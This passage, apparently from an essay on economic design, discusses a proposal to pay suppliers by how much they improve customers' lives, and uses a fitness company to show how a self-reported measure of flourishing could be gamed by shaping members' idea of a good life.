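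One of their proposals comes closest to testing values by living with them. Organisations would negotiate on behalf of thousands of customers and pay suppliers according to how much each contributes to the customers' lives, as the customers themselves understand this. A fitness company would earn money when its members stayed energetic over the years, not when they paid for memberships they had stopped using. Members would learn from experience whether the service was worth having, and the company's income would depend on what they found. To pay fairly, the organisation would need a measure of flourishing that suppliers could not manipulate, and nobody yet has one. A company that sees its members every week can influence both how fit they become and what they think fitness is. If the measure relied on members' own reports, the company could raise its income by lowering their idea of a good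 life to match what it sells.
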